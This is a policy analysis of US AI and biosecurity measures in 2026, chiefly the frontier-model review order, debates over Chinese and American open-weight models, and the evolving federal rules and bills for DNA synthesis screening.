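Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mainly about cybersecurity, but it also gives the government a way to examine some models before release. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes the process. Agencies first develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

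The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and then decides which models qualify, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. Participation is voluntary, and nothing in the order may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before release. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or can publish its model even after an unfavorable review.

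The order selects models by their ability at cyber tasks and does not consider their ability in biology. A general model good enough at cyber tasks to qualify will often be strong in biology too, and officials with early access could test for both. But the order would miss a model that was unusually strong only in biology. Evo 2 has no cyber skills, so neither it nor a far more capable successor could qualify. Executive Order 14110 had dealt with this problem, though crudely, by setting a separate threshold for biological models.

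According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026), the order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework. The framework that followed in August reportedly exempts US open-weight models. The administration did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether the exemption covers every American open model or only those below some level of capability.

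### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, released the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees had examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. They also asked whether US strategy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

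In its report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the spread of these models to that of Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove. It argues that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from American models and that Beijing wants foreign companies to become dependent on its technology. On security, the chairmen's foreword concentrates on cyberattacks. It cites an American developer's report that the newest open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

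The public part of the report does not mention biology in its five headline findings or in the headings of its recommendations, but the report also has a classified annex. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, does list biological weapons development among the concerns that Chinese AI raises, and open-weight release among the ways such systems spread.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including building an American open-weight program, evaluating Chinese models systematically and barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The evaluations could easily cover biological misuse. The bar would do nothing to prevent it, because it applies only to contractors and infrastructure operators, and someone planning an attack could still download the weights.

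### The arguments over open models

#### Competing with China

Supporters of American open models argue that companies will use open-weight models anyway, so the United States should offer good ones. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the leading closed models the US has bet on could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In September 2026, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models while publicizing the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

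Some evidence suggests that American models can attract users. CAISI found that a month after its release, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same stage. But it also had only a tenth as many as DeepSeek R1, so Chinese open models can be popular too. Download counts also do not show what people do with a model.

This argument is about influence and dependence, and it applies poorly to biological misuse. A company that chooses a model for its price, support and reputation may well switch to an American one, but a person seeking help with a weapon would pick whichever model was most useful, and the Chinese models would still be available. If the American model is more capable in biology than the Chinese ones, releasing it to compete with China increases the help available to everyone, including people in China.

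#### The exemption

The reported exemption for US open-weight models fits the Action Plan's position that release is up to the developer. It spares universities and small companies a review meant for the strongest models. Open models are also usually less capable than closed ones, and if the government has already tested a closed model with the same abilities, reviewing the open one may reveal little.

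Critics can answer that the exemption removes early review where it would be most useful, because the developer of an open model has no chance to act after publication. Testing closed models also gives no warning about a specialized biological model that has no closed equivalent. But ending the exemption would change little for biology as long as the order selects models by cyber capability and lets developers ignore the findings. To address biological risk, the government would also need to select models by testing their biological capability, and to agree on how to respond to a bad result.

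#### What export controls can reach

Export licensing depends on an identifiable company that holds something and wants to send it abroad, so it cannot control weights that are already public. The January 2025 rule therefore exempted published models. A different rule could in principle treat the first publication of American weights as an export, which would raise the free-speech questions that commenters put to NTIA. Even that rule would not cover weights that a Chinese company publishes from China, because they are not American exports.

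Export controls may have more effect on future models. The Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement of controls on advanced chips, which Chinese developers need to train their next models. The House chairmen want to penalize companies that copy abilities from American closed models. If copying explains much of China's progress, as they argue, preventing it would lengthen NTIA's "policymaking runway". Both measures could delay dangerous biological capabilities in open models, although neither targets biology specifically.

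Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. Washington does not directly control what Chinese developers publish, which makes diplomacy relevant. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, written as Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to discuss AI safety, points to the limits of relying on safeguards that developers control. An agreement with Beijing to test models for biological risks before publishing their weights could affect Chinese releases in a way that US export rules cannot, if both governments were willing to hold back models that failed.

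## How does the government try to stop biological misuse at the point where DNA is ordered?

To turn a genetic sequence from an AI model into something physical, a person needs DNA or RNA, which laboratories often buy from companies that make it to order. A company that checks its orders can stop a dangerous one whether the buyer used a closed American model, an open-weight Chinese model or no AI at all. These checks would count as a control on materials in NTIA's decision matrix.

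Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that AI now affects nearly every step of developing a biological weapon, but that researchers still see synthesis as the main place to intercept misuse. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the idea of intercepting misuse there to 2002, when scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without using any natural virus. Four years later, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome. Scientists had helped choose the piece to be as harmless as possible. By then, some sellers screened orders voluntarily, but many did not.

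### How a seller checks an order

Synthesis screening covers both the sequence and the customer. Software compares each order with databases that include "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to disease or toxicity. Under long-standing federal guidance, the software flags an order if its closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin. The seller also confirms the customer's identity and looks for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the person's job.

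A flagged order is often innocent, because vaccine and treatment developers need some of the same sequences. A specialist therefore reviews the match, asks what the material is for and checks that the customer does legitimate research. If doubts remain, the seller can refuse the order and contact the FBI. The seller also keeps records that could help investigators later.

The specialist's time is expensive and makes up a growing share of an order's cost as synthetic DNA gets cheaper. Every screening policy therefore involves a trade-off, because a longer list of sequences catches more dangerous orders but also produces more false alarms for sellers to investigate and more delays for researchers.

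### The 2024 framework

Section 4.4(b) of Executive Order 14110 led to OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released in April 2024 and revised that September. As a condition of federal life sciences funding, researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from sellers that followed the framework. The same condition applied to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory.

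OSTP planned to introduce screening in two stages, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains. From 26 April 2025, sellers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the single letters of DNA or RNA). From 13 October 2026, they would screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, check for some hazardous sequences from unregulated organisms, and look for short pieces that a buyer could assemble into a sequence of concern.

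The framework relied on sellers to attest that they complied. Executive Order 14110 had told NIST to develop technical specifications and ways to check conformity, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Epstein and colleagues found that neither agency had produced these by the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government therefore had no finished method for testing whether a seller's statement to a buyer was true.

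### Executive Order 14292 and the Action Plan

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The goal hardly changed. The new order, as quoted by EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, calls for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same three adjectives as in Biden's order.

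The new order put more weight on enforcement and on buyers without federal funding. It called for legislative proposals within 180 days. ARI welcomed the call for legislation as necessary in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), because a funding condition doesn't apply to buyers who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

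The AI Action Plan came out 11 days before OSTP's deadline. Its section headed "Invest in Biosecurity" recommended three actions:

- require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and enforce this instead of relying on voluntary attestation
- bring government and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers
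- build and update AI evaluations related to national security, through CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions.

The data-sharing proposal addresses the problem that a customer refused by one supplier can try another. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so better software at any one company cannot solve this. A drawback of sharing is that customers expect suppliers to keep their research plans confidential.

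### Fifteen months without a replacement

OSTP missed the 3 August 2025 deadline. More than a year later, the page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services, still said that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that an update would follow. The funding condition in Executive Order 14292 depended on the updated framework, so in practice researchers had no current federal standard to follow when ordering DNA.

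Older federal laws still restricted who could possess or export certain pathogens and some of their genetic material, and a supplier could be liable for sending regulated material to someone without authorization. But no federal law required suppliers to screen orders in general. Screening relied on voluntary guidance from 2023 and on the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen sequences and customers.

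The White House biosecurity team also shrank from about 30 people at the end of the Biden administration, and at times no official worked on the subject full-time, the Washington Post reported on 17 August 2026. This account comes from *США усиливают биобезопасность из-за риска применения ИИ для создания патогенов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT. The administration was preparing stronger defenses against biological attack, partly because of AI, but the new screening policy had still not appeared.

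That August, scientists were debating a different federal biosecurity action, a policy on dangerous research. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each review a project and attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories before funding or work can proceed. The prohibited work includes dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The policy also sets up an independent review body. It covers risks from AI as well, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

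Scientists' reactions were mixed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter controls, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply the policy's wording too permissively or too restrictively. The policy may prevent accidents and reckless projects in funded laboratories, but it does little about someone who hides their purpose and orders DNA privately.

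### The national screening policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers", according to an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

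| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own attestation | Certification, using screening software that NIST has verified |
| Minimum length screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on buyers when a machine is sold | Checks on buyers, and the machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized |
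| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and screening services report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

A laboratory might buy a benchtop machine for a legitimate purpose and someone else might later misuse it, which checks at the point of sale wouldn't catch. The new policy addresses this by requiring approval for each job the machine runs, with limited offline use allowed under conditions that NIST has verified.

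The penalties apply to federally funded buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so falsely claiming to comply carries legal risk. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control how their staff buy DNA.

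The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027. The 2024 framework it replaced would have introduced the stricter 50-nucleotide length standard in October 2026. The new policy delays that standard by another year but makes verification much stronger.

#### What depends on NIST

NIST has to write the standards for screening and customer verification, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and verify the software. It will also red-team suppliers by testing whether they catch orders they should stop. This addresses the main weakness of the 2024 framework, under which suppliers assessed themselves.

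It also means a delay at NIST could hold up everything else. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told the journal Science that the move from voluntary to verified screening is real progress, but that NIST has a lot to do in a short time with uncertain funding. His comments are reported in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article in the Chinese newspaper China Science Daily. As NTI notes, the policy itself makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The agency's unfinished work under Executive Order 14110 is another reason to take this worry seriously.

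#### How well does screening work?

The published tests mostly evaluate screening software. Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compares how well tools separate sequences of concern from harmless ones. Mehta and Hopkins call the results of NIST's work on such benchmarks encouraging.

Screening is harder when AI has redesigned a sequence so that it no longer closely resembles anything on a list. In a 2025 paper in Science, which Mehta and Hopkins cite, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and found that existing screening software could not reliably detect the new versions. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions that the team considered most likely to keep their function. The team did not make the proteins, so it could not say how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. The result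 suggests that screening can keep up with AI design tools if someone keeps testing and updating it. Mehta and Hopkins favor standards based on what a sequence does, because a fixed list of known sequences could quickly become obsolete.

Good screening software helps little if suppliers don't run it or don't follow up its warnings. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

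### Gaps in the policy

Most criticism of the November policy concerns its reach. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects it to make misuse harder but told Science that some key wording is vague. According to 王, his main concerns are that someone could split purchases among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole order, and that the policy binds only researchers with federal funding.

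The new reporting rules may help a little with orders divided among companies. If screening services send flagged orders to the same federal authorities, officials could connect suspicious requests made to different companies, but they would still miss orders that were never flagged. The data sharing that the Action Plan proposed would address the problem more directly, though industry would need to agree on what to share and how to protect customers' confidential work.

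The policy relies on suppliers to extend screening to buyers without federal funding. It encourages agencies to implement it so that screening covers all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this. Suppliers with many university customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do.

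US screening rules could still have a large effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of world purchases of synthetic DNA at 30–40%. They argue that requiring screening for access to the US market could reduce risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would also have to comply. That estimate assumes rules for the whole market, which the November policy does not provide. The share of orders covered also probably overstates the protection, since someone with bad intentions can look for a supplier the rules don't cover.

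Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raises further problems:

- *Other countries.* The policy applies only in the United States. The European Union is considering a law that would require screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue, but the United Kingdom has only voluntary guidance.
- *Machines already in use.* The new controls cover newly sold benchtop synthesizers. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older machines, but does not require it.
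- *Other routes to a pathogen.* Scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, so controls on synthesis cannot cover everything.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defenses that would help in any pandemic. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, likewise describes screening as one of several layers of defense. She also supports managed access (limiting sensitive tools to suitable users), which is hard to apply to open-weight models.

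### The bills to cover every buyer

Only Congress can easily close the gap for buyers without federal money. The leading proposal is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on synthesis security. Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers, according to the sponsors' statement, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (Washington Examiner), which supports universal screening, says the duty would apply to every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and tests of compliance.

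The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law when NTI reviewed them on 12 November. Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. NTI wants a combined bill early in the new Congress, with binding rules within a year of enactment, a review every two years and tests that include AI-designed sequences.

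Support for a law is unusually broad. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in such a law because it would regulate DNA suppliers, not their own models. The manufacturers' support carries more weight because they would bear the cost, although those that already screen would benefit from a rule that stopped rivals from saving money by skipping it.

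Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules could protect the position of large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Free screening software reduces this problem, though small suppliers would still need people to investigate flagged orders. Another objection is that technology changes faster than legislation, which is why a federal working group preferred voluntary guidance in 2007. S. 3741 partly addresses this by leaving the technical details to Commerce Department regulations. A statute would be harder to undo than the November policy, which a future president could withdraw as Trump withdrew Executive Order 14110.
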